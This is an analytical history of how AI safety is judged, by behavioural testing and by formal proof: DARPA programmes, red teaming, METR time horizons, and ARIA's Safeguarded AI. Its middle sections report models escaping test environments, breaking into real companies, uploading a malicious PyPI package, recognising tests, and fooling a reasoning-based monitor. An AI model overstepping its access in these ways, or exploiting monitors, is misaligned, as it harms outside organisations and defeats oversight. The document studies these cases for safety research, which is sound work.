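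DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ, 2024) says that evaluators give AI systems the kind of quizzes they would give a person, with no reason to believe that the answers would stay the same if someone reworded the questions. To address this, the AIQ program has mathematicians derive results about how a model's performance carries over to new problems, and separate teams check those results by experiment. The program has two 18-month phases and uses open models such as Llama. For single problems, a theory has to predict a model's test score to within 5 percent. Later, the theories have to cover whole classes of problems, and then predict which of two models will do better at, for example, logical reasoning.

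DARPA calls these results guarantees, but they are weaker than the guarantees for seL4. A theorem about seL4 applies to every run, while a theory that meets AIQ's standard predicts a score, which is usually an average. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests. A theory that predicts no dangerous answers would be off by only 0.01 percentage points on the share of safe answers, yet it would miss every dangerous one. An accurate prediction would still improve on a benchmark score alone, because a buyer wants to know how a model will do on untested tasks. In the abstract for a 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, AIQ's manager, Shafto, still described evaluation as "almost exclusively empirical", with essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in use. He promised to take stock of the program's first year.

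SABER deals with another weakness of laboratory evidence. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most attacks on AI have taken place in settings where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. An attack that succeeds there may fail on a muddy road. A real enemy may also combine attacks on AI with jamming or an ordinary break-in. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". That conclusion is striking after GARD, though GARD had deliberately excluded military systems.

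The program plans two exercises of nine months each, one against a self-driving ground vehicle and one against a drone. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the manager's briefing, defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and money the attack took, scaled for comparison, and the weights θ add up to one. A cheap, quick attack that nearly stops the vehicle gives a high R. The red team is meant to raise R by 20 percent over its first attempt within six months, and by 40 percent within nine.

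Suppose the three weights are equal and the first attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P = 0.5, with T = 0.6 and C = 0.7. Then R is about 1.67. If the team learns to mount the same attack in half the time, R rises to 2, which meets the 20 percent target although the vehicle is no worse off than before. This improvement is useful to measure because an enemy would also want faster attacks. But R measures how good the attackers have become and puts no upper limit on what a better team could do. The program's plan also covers vehicles and drones that recognize things, not general-purpose language models. Bastian calls 1/R a stand-in for the security risk, but it falls as the attacks improve, so a lower value indicates more risk.

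## Frontier laboratories judge models by behavior, 2016 to 2026

While DARPA's teams proved theorems about small networks and tested defenses against adversarial stickers, the companies that built the largest networks came to rely on observed behavior as evidence. They train a model, watch what it does, and retrain it if they dislike what they see.

### Safety as an experimental subject

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to study accidents in machine learning without invoking superintelligence, because they thought such talk led to imprecise speculation. Four of the six researchers worked at Google or OpenAI. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 about whether testing could justify trust in an advanced AI.

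"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. Its owners can't check every decision, so it has to judge for itself which stray objects are rubbish. It may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while learning to mop, or try to wash a pet with soap if it has never seen one. The paper proposed experiments for each problem that researchers could run immediately. For unfamiliar conditions, it suggested training a speech recognizer on standard recordings and checking whether its confidence drops on noisy recordings or new accents.

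"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) praised an effort to verify the software that keeps aircraft from colliding, but turned away from formal verification, which it said was often not feasible for modern machine learning. It described MIRI's research as more philosophical and not much concerned with such systems. The paper still expressed hope for "statistical assurances" about how often a system would fail in new conditions, and for machine learning systems to have contracts, as ordinary software does, that would hold even when the world differs from the training data. The HACMS air team also used contracts, but they are common in software engineering, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

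Researchers at DeepMind soon built a set of small test worlds much like one the 2016 paper had called for. In the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave an agent a reward it could observe and a hidden second score for how well it did what its designers wanted. An agent that does badly even when the two scores match has a robustness problem, but if the scores differ, the designers have a specification problem because they are rewarding the wrong thing. In one world the supervisor is sometimes absent, to test whether the agent behaves well only when someone is watching. Two standard learning agents did poorly across the set.

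The hidden score is possible only because the worlds are grids small enough for a designer to write down everything that matters, which nobody can do for a chatbot.

In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers added assurance as a third area of their field, alongside specification and robustness. They used the term for ways to monitor and control a system while it runs, such as inspecting its internals or interrupting it. The engineers' meaning is broader because it includes showing that the monitor works, without which the monitor adds no confidence in the system.

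Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues more fully for experiments. Anthropic wrote that science rarely moves fast without constant checks against reality, and that there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to explore "from the armchair alone". It warned that theorists may fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It also argued that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models.

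That last argument is convenient for a company that sells such models. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict, writing that research of this kind could speed up the dangerous technology it is meant to make safe. It also conceded much of what Yudkowsky had argued with his smiling AI. It wrote that in the most pessimistic scenarios, everything might look fine until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic therefore proposed to assume that it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Regulators have put a number on what counts as sufficient for airliners, but there is no agreed number for frontier models.

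### Red teams with and without a claim to test

In American war games during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union and tried to defeat American plans. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and by the early 2020s AI laboratories were using the term for people who try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic divided its research into a "blue team" side that develops alignment methods and a "red team" side that exposes their limits. The term was already so common in civilian security that the laboratories' use of it is not evidence that they drew directly on defense research.

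The HACMS attackers spent six weeks testing the engineers' claim that a hostile program could not get out of its partition. If they had gotten one out, the engineers would have known that a particular theorem rested on a false assumption.

Laboratory red teams often search without a specific claim to refute. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models and deliberately left the definition of "harmful" to the attackers' judgment. An open search can find failures that nobody thought to list. But if the attackers find nothing in six weeks, it is hard to say what they have failed to refute, and the result is evidence mainly about those people and those six weeks. If they had instead spent the six weeks trying to escape from a partition, their failure would be evidence for a definite statement about the partition.

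The effects of a repair are also harder to predict in a model than in ordinary software, where an engineer who closes a hole can trace what the change does. A laboratory usually repairs a model by training it on the successful attacks, and nobody can work out in advance which other attacks this will stop. Similarly, the tiger teams of the 1970s found that patches tended to open new holes.

### Redwood's attempt at very high reliability

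Redwood Research, the nonprofit that later tested AI control, tried to measure how much repeated attack and training can achieve. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a deliberately simple task. A language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, in which no character may be injured. A separate classifier scores each proposed sentence for injury, and the system discards any that score too high. An injury that gets past the classifier counts as a catastrophe.

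Redwood trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled snippets, then put it through three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The highlighting was a kind of saliency map, a method usually used to understand networks.

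The system could be very strict because the language model could write another sentence whenever one was rejected. Redwood set the limit at about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier then rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. People comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences chose the filtered ones 49.4 percent of the time, so the filter barely affected quality. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the system's reliability to this strict limit and doubt that every open-ended task would allow one.

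They then tested the classifier on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. It missed two of those 2,447. The original classifier, trained before any attacks, had also missed two, and one intermediate version had missed three, so the project's largest test could not show whether the attacks had helped.

The test also could not establish a very low failure rate. With no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, and with two failures it is about 6.3/n. Two misses in 2,447 injurious snippets therefore give an upper bound of 0.26 percent, or about one miss in 390. To show a rate below one in a million, Redwood would have needed about three million injurious snippets without a miss. Only 2.4 percent of the snippets contained an injury, so people would have had to label more than 120 million snippets.

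Redwood therefore also measured how long a successful attack took. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Training had roughly doubled the time an attack took, but someone who spent an hour could usually still find a failure.

The remaining failures were mostly milder. One snippet that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the worst in a sample of snippets that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But when Redwood's researchers attacked the final system themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, so the findings depended on who was attacking, as they had with the tiger teams.

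Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had proposed the project, and Redwood paid for it, so its documented roots are in alignment research. It was also unusually similar in form to the HACMS tests, with attackers trying to refute one precise claim. Although any reader can recognize the kind of failure it tested for, the failure rate stayed far above what an engineer would accept for a catastrophe.

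### How evaluations support a release

Laboratories can avoid estimating such rates for some dangers by testing what a model is able to do. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it does not matter how often it would be willing to. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet matching safety standards. It and other laboratories have since adopted such policies. Evaluators test a model before release, and the company promises stronger safeguards if the model has reached a threshold.

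One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. If a model completes a step once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure, while one who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one success. Elicitation therefore includes many attempts, good tools and sometimes extra training. Testers also switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. The release decision usually depends on showing that the model can't do something, and weak elicitation makes that conclusion too easy to reach.

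A model may also be dangerous because of what it enables a person to do, which human-uplift trials measure directly. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI help. Four of those with AI (5.2 percent) completed a core set of tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI laboratories had also released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

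*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a pilot that compares two models instead. Each participant had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

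A single test cannot settle whether a model has reached certain thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains one such threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model reaches it when overall progress in AI capabilities is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought Anthropic already had.

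METR had meanwhile studied the question from inside the company. It could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, as buyers in the 1980s had to trust the Pentagon's evaluators.

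METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results for models going back to 2019. The usual calculation assumes that

odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

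A horizon measures ability and is a poor guide to reliability. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a fifth as long. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so 5^β = 4 and β is about 0.86. By the same formula, the model would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart of horizons often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

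Even that figure is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming such a simple curve. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

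The laboratory publishes its results, including unfavorable ones, in a system card, a long report released with the model. According to Anthropic, in earlier testing Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched a computer for other users' credentials. A reader cannot easily learn from such an entry how often the behavior will occur in use or how serious it will be.

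### What ten thousand clean trials allow

If a developer runs 10,000 trials of a model and sees no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the same statistical bound that applies to aircraft software. A popular chatbot can reach a billion uses within days, and that failure rate would produce 300,000 serious failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion trials without a serious failure. Developers of trained networks also lack most of the design evidence that lets aircraft makers test less.

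The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and models increasingly detect when they don't. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to being in a test.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) tests are evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the bound on its failure rate there becomes

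3/(n(1 − r)).

If a model recognizes 99 percent of its tests as tests, only 100 of 10,000 clean trials count as evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. At that rate, a billion uses could include 30 million failures. Nobody knows what share of tests a real model recognizes, since it can recognize a test without mentioning it.

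A model that thinks it is in a test may also do things it would not do if it thought the consequences were real. In 2026, several models attacked real systems while believing, or at least saying, that they were in a test.

### The tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the field, reports that this led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In August it found a fourth incident that had happened in January.

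All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard when testing the limits of what a model can do.

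Anthropic published a longer assessment in September. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. To register there, the model tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then registered with a disposable email address. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

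Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote, and thought its reasoning had been biased toward whatever allowed the task to continue.

Anthropic reached this view through experiments, much as the Charles River team had worked out what its game player was doing by changing one thing at a time. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in about 1 percent of its actions.

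The researchers then went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and added evidence that the target was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without the added evidence. If the mistaken belief had been causing the behavior, weakening it should have changed that rate more. The model dropped the planned route only when the researchers stated flatly that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

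In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 realized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. In a separate incident, an unreleased research model tested whether the internet it was using was real, wrongly concluded that it was a copy, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. When Anthropic reran the moment of discovery, the model stopped in only about 5 percent of runs. The original incident alone would have made the model look much more cautious than it was.

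Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they did or had goals beyond the exercise. It thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online during a test. A configuration error cannot explain this case, because Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

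### Why the release tests missed it

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the potential for misbehavior this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted systems. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

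In the July count, by contrast, six of 141,006 runs had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. If failures had occurred at random at that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have had a 65 percent chance of missing them all. The two figures measure different things, since the runs involved different models and tasks. But they show how misleading an average can be when a failure is common in one kind of situation and almost absent elsewhere.

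The 82 percent is not a reliable forecast either, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model's output also expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake. A more realistic test would help, but a perfectly realistic test of whether a model attacks real companies would have to involve real companies.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. The training for one included impossible tasks, on which the model earned a reward only for accepting that they were impossible. The other version was trained without these exercises and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released this second version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its tests had detected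 the difference but were too noisy to establish that it mattered.

One of the monitors would also have missed the attack. It read the model's reasoning along with its actions and flagged only about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did, because references to simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the actions as harmless. It flagged about half when given only the actions. This suggests that monitors should be careful about trusting the reasoning of the models they monitor.

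### The case for judging by behavior

The same episode supports the use of behavioral methods. Before it, Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. Its researchers found the problem by reading what a model had done, then built tests for it and compared eleven models, all within a few weeks. A proof can only cover a property that somebody has already stated, and nobody had stated this one. Finding the problem before it reached other people's computers would have been better, but a formal specification would probably have missed it too.

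People can also recognize many failures that they cannot define. Redwood's contractors could tell whether a character had been hurt, though no formula describes every sentence in which that happens. The same is true of most harmful chatbot answers.

Tests are also faster than proofs. The seL4 proof took about 11 person-years, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A developer can run existing tests on a new model almost immediately, whereas a proof about one network does not apply to the next. Tests are also better at comparing models than at measuring absolute risk. Mythos 5's 82 percent may be far from its true rate in any real setting, but the gap between it and the newer models is good evidence that something improved.

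Still, the tests have to keep getting harder, and METR's experience suggests that this is becoming difficult. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Its February progress report (METR, 2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were solving almost all of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows that this made the results imprecise. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

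The overall trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the normal differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3.

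In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that, on new and harder tasks, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a test set whose hardest tasks are four times as long as the current horizon would be out of date in a little over seven months. In eleven months the horizon would pass 200 hours, and one task of that length would take a skilled person more than five working weeks. METR also has to find, pay and time the people who attempt these tasks, and it already warns that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited.

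The new tasks also had answers that a program can check. Much of what laboratories want to know is harder to score, such as whether a model can choose a good research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two attempts to test judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

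## Proof returns as a safety program, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers concluded from the limits of testing that AI safety needed proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that people could be sure of controlling AI as capable as themselves only if they built it to provably meet requirements they set. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make this practical soon by helping with the proofs. Max Tegmark, a physicist, had co-written the 2015 research priorities that cited seL4 and HACMS.

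At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Tegmark, Stuart Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and David Dalrymple, a program director at the British research agency ARIA, discovered how similar their plans were. The following May, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) combined those plans into one approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and credited the summit as a key cause of the paper. The 17 researchers still argued that advanced AI would need such guarantees, but they presented proof as part of a portfolio that also included tests.

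### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is an approach to producing quantitative safety guarantees from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification. In a theorem of the form "if φ, then ψ", the world model supplies φ and the specification supplies ψ.

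The AI's policy, π, is the rule that chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action, and gives the possible results with their probabilities. The specification assigns π and m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an injury. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the answer falls within a permitted range. Where nobody can justify a probability, m can list the possible results without one, and the proof has to cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and readable.

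Many proofs about neural networks don't include a world model. The proofs about ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, showed which advice the networks give for which inputs, but not that an aircraft following the advice would miss the other aircraft, because that would require a model of how aircraft move.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

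| Component | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
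| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: a tool that adapts its attacks to the system's responses | 10: a proven bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

On this scale, a laboratory's standard test set is a level 2 verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the system's possible behavior it has not yet covered. The seL4 proof would be level 9, because people will not read its 200,000 lines. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because people have to trust only the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. Maurer had made a similar point in 1979.

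The ranking ignores difficulty, and nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why evaluations alone cannot provide high assurance. Most are familiar limits of testing, including missed failures, hidden backdoors and test inputs that differ from those in use. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car's clean record could also stop applying if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

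They also point to bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. Engineers later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade by developing better theory. This is good evidence for theory, but not for proof in particular. Bridge engineers calculate loads, add a safety margin and inspect the result without proving a theorem about the finished bridge.

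### A proven bound on a robot forklift

Suppose a company wants to run a robot forklift among its warehouse staff. The specification requires the forklift to be stationary whenever a person is within one meter. The world model describes the floor, brakes that occasionally respond late, a laser with distance errors of up to five centimeters, and people who move in any direction at up to three meters per second. The verifier proves that, in this model, the controller violates the specification with probability at most δ = 10⁻⁶ in an eight-hour shift.

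That bound applies to the model, and the company wants to know about the warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to connect the two. If the model is wrong with probability of at most ε at each step, it stays right for n steps with probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that the real forklift breaks the rule is therefore at most

δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per second, a shift has 28,800 steps. If ε is one in a million, the bound comes to about 2.8 percent per shift, or one shift in 35. Nearly all of that comes from possible errors in the model, so a better proof about the controller would hardly lower the bound.

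To bring the model's share down to one in a million, ε would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. By the usual 95 percent bound, the company could show this by observation only if the model stayed right for three million shifts. Testing the forklift directly to one failure in a million would take the same number of shifts.

The proof is still useful because evidence about the model is easier to get. The company can film ordinary warehouses without putting anyone at risk, and can reuse what it learns for its next controller. It can also choose a more cautious model, such as one in which people move at up to six meters per second, though the forklift will stop more often. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend adding a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The 2.8 percent is also a worst case, since most errors in the model would hurt nobody.

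Some assumptions do not appear in the formula. One meter may be too short a distance, since a tall load can topple onto someone standing two meters away. Somebody also has to check that the forklift on the floor runs the verified code.

### Objections and replies

Critics concentrated on world models, which are also the forklift's weak point. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out failures caused by bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, roughly four-fifths of the risk would remain even if the software were flawless.

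Dalrymple and colleagues had answered part of this in advance. A world model can include its own uncertainty, as ε does for the forklift. Every other safety method also depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because an AI's own model may be accurate without being readable, and an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about all of them.

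Omohundro defended the approach in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He said that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible. Another commenter doubted that the laws would be enough, because physicists rely on experiments to choose their approximations. The commenter argued that someone who knew the laws but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under pressure.

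A model also needs initial measurements. Dickson noted that a team at Google had spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so nobody will soon be able to simulate a particular person. The forklift's verifier doesn't need such a simulation, because it treats a person as something that moves at up to three meters per second, and the laser only has to locate that person to within five centimeters. Dickson's objection is much stronger when the harm depends on what happens inside a body or a mind, as with a new virus or a misleading answer from a chatbot.

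In the argument about viruses, Dickson read the advocates as proposing to prove that any given DNA sequence was harmless, which would require simulating its effects on the human body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter replied that the 2024 paper proposed only machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is far easier because the machine can compare each order with a list. But Dickson's reading was fair for another of the paper's examples, an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound.

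Harm is hard to specify even when everything involved is software. One commenter, who likes the idea of programs that carry their own proofs, thought it realistic to prove that a program resists attack. Proving that it will never damage another system is harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, and nobody can list all such bugs in a specification.

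Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may work in normal conditions and fail once an AI optimizes for it. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. That is true, but a wrong specification does more damage when it comes with a guarantee, because people may leave out other precautions. De Millo and his coauthors called this the Titanic effect.

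Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic but was giving his own view, turned down an offer to co-write the 2024 paper. He supported the research but thought the paper was uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He preferred that researchers list the dangers and argue directly about whether each one is real. He also said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant because rounding errors cause bugs.

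The two sides made a bet to test part of their disagreement. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) had proposed a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, and Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that it would not work. Goldhaber wins only if someone produces a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and experts then try and fail to pick the lock by the end of 2027. He later put his chances below 10 percent because no suitable project had started.

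Commenters immediately disagreed about what "picking" meant, even though a lock is about as simple as a security device can be. One asked whether it included using a custom-built machine that did something no lock designer had thought of. Another described an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape. Anyone writing a proof would first have to settle what counts as picking.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

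Dalrymple was meanwhile funding the idea with public money through ARIA. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write a world model and a specification, and would also search for proofs. Developers would adapt a powerful model into a network that was easier to verify. The program had separate parts for tools, machine learning and applications. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the whole system in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

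Dalrymple also hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade companies and governments to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. They might agree, but they would not wait forever or give up all the profit. He estimated that people expected the necessary research to take 30 years and to yield 3 percent of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime. If a demonstration changed those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent, cooperation would become rational in his simplified model.

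Frontier AI improved faster than the plan had assumed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He saw much less value in paying a team to develop abilities that commercial models would soon have anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team for the main machine-learning phase, ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping the phase immediately, and they did. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to verification tools.

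ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications such as power grids. Its program page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan had assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that progress had disproved this. Existing projects in the £59 million program continued, including one whose researchers interviewed more than 80 people who manage medicine supply chains.

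In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge of ARIA's program, Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over. Ammann had co-written the 2024 paper and helped run the program from the start.

That May, Ammann wrote in a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program would instead make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in parallel, using a shared database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a check. Some of the proofs would use "neural certificates". A neural certificate for a power grid works like the falling quantity in Maurer's proof about a sorting program, except that a trained network supplies the quantity and a small trusted program checks that it falls.

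This is a considerable retreat from the original plan, in which the gatekeeper would decide what a powerful AI may do. Verified software only protects some of the things an AI might attack. ARIA gave politics and the speed of AI progress as its reasons, not a failure of the mathematics, so the change is little evidence about whether a gatekeeper would have worked.

Ammann also took up one of Dickson's objections and listed it as an open problem. Dickson had asked how people would know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof, especially when they reach it over the internet. Ammann wrote that a proof's value is limited by who is willing to act on it.

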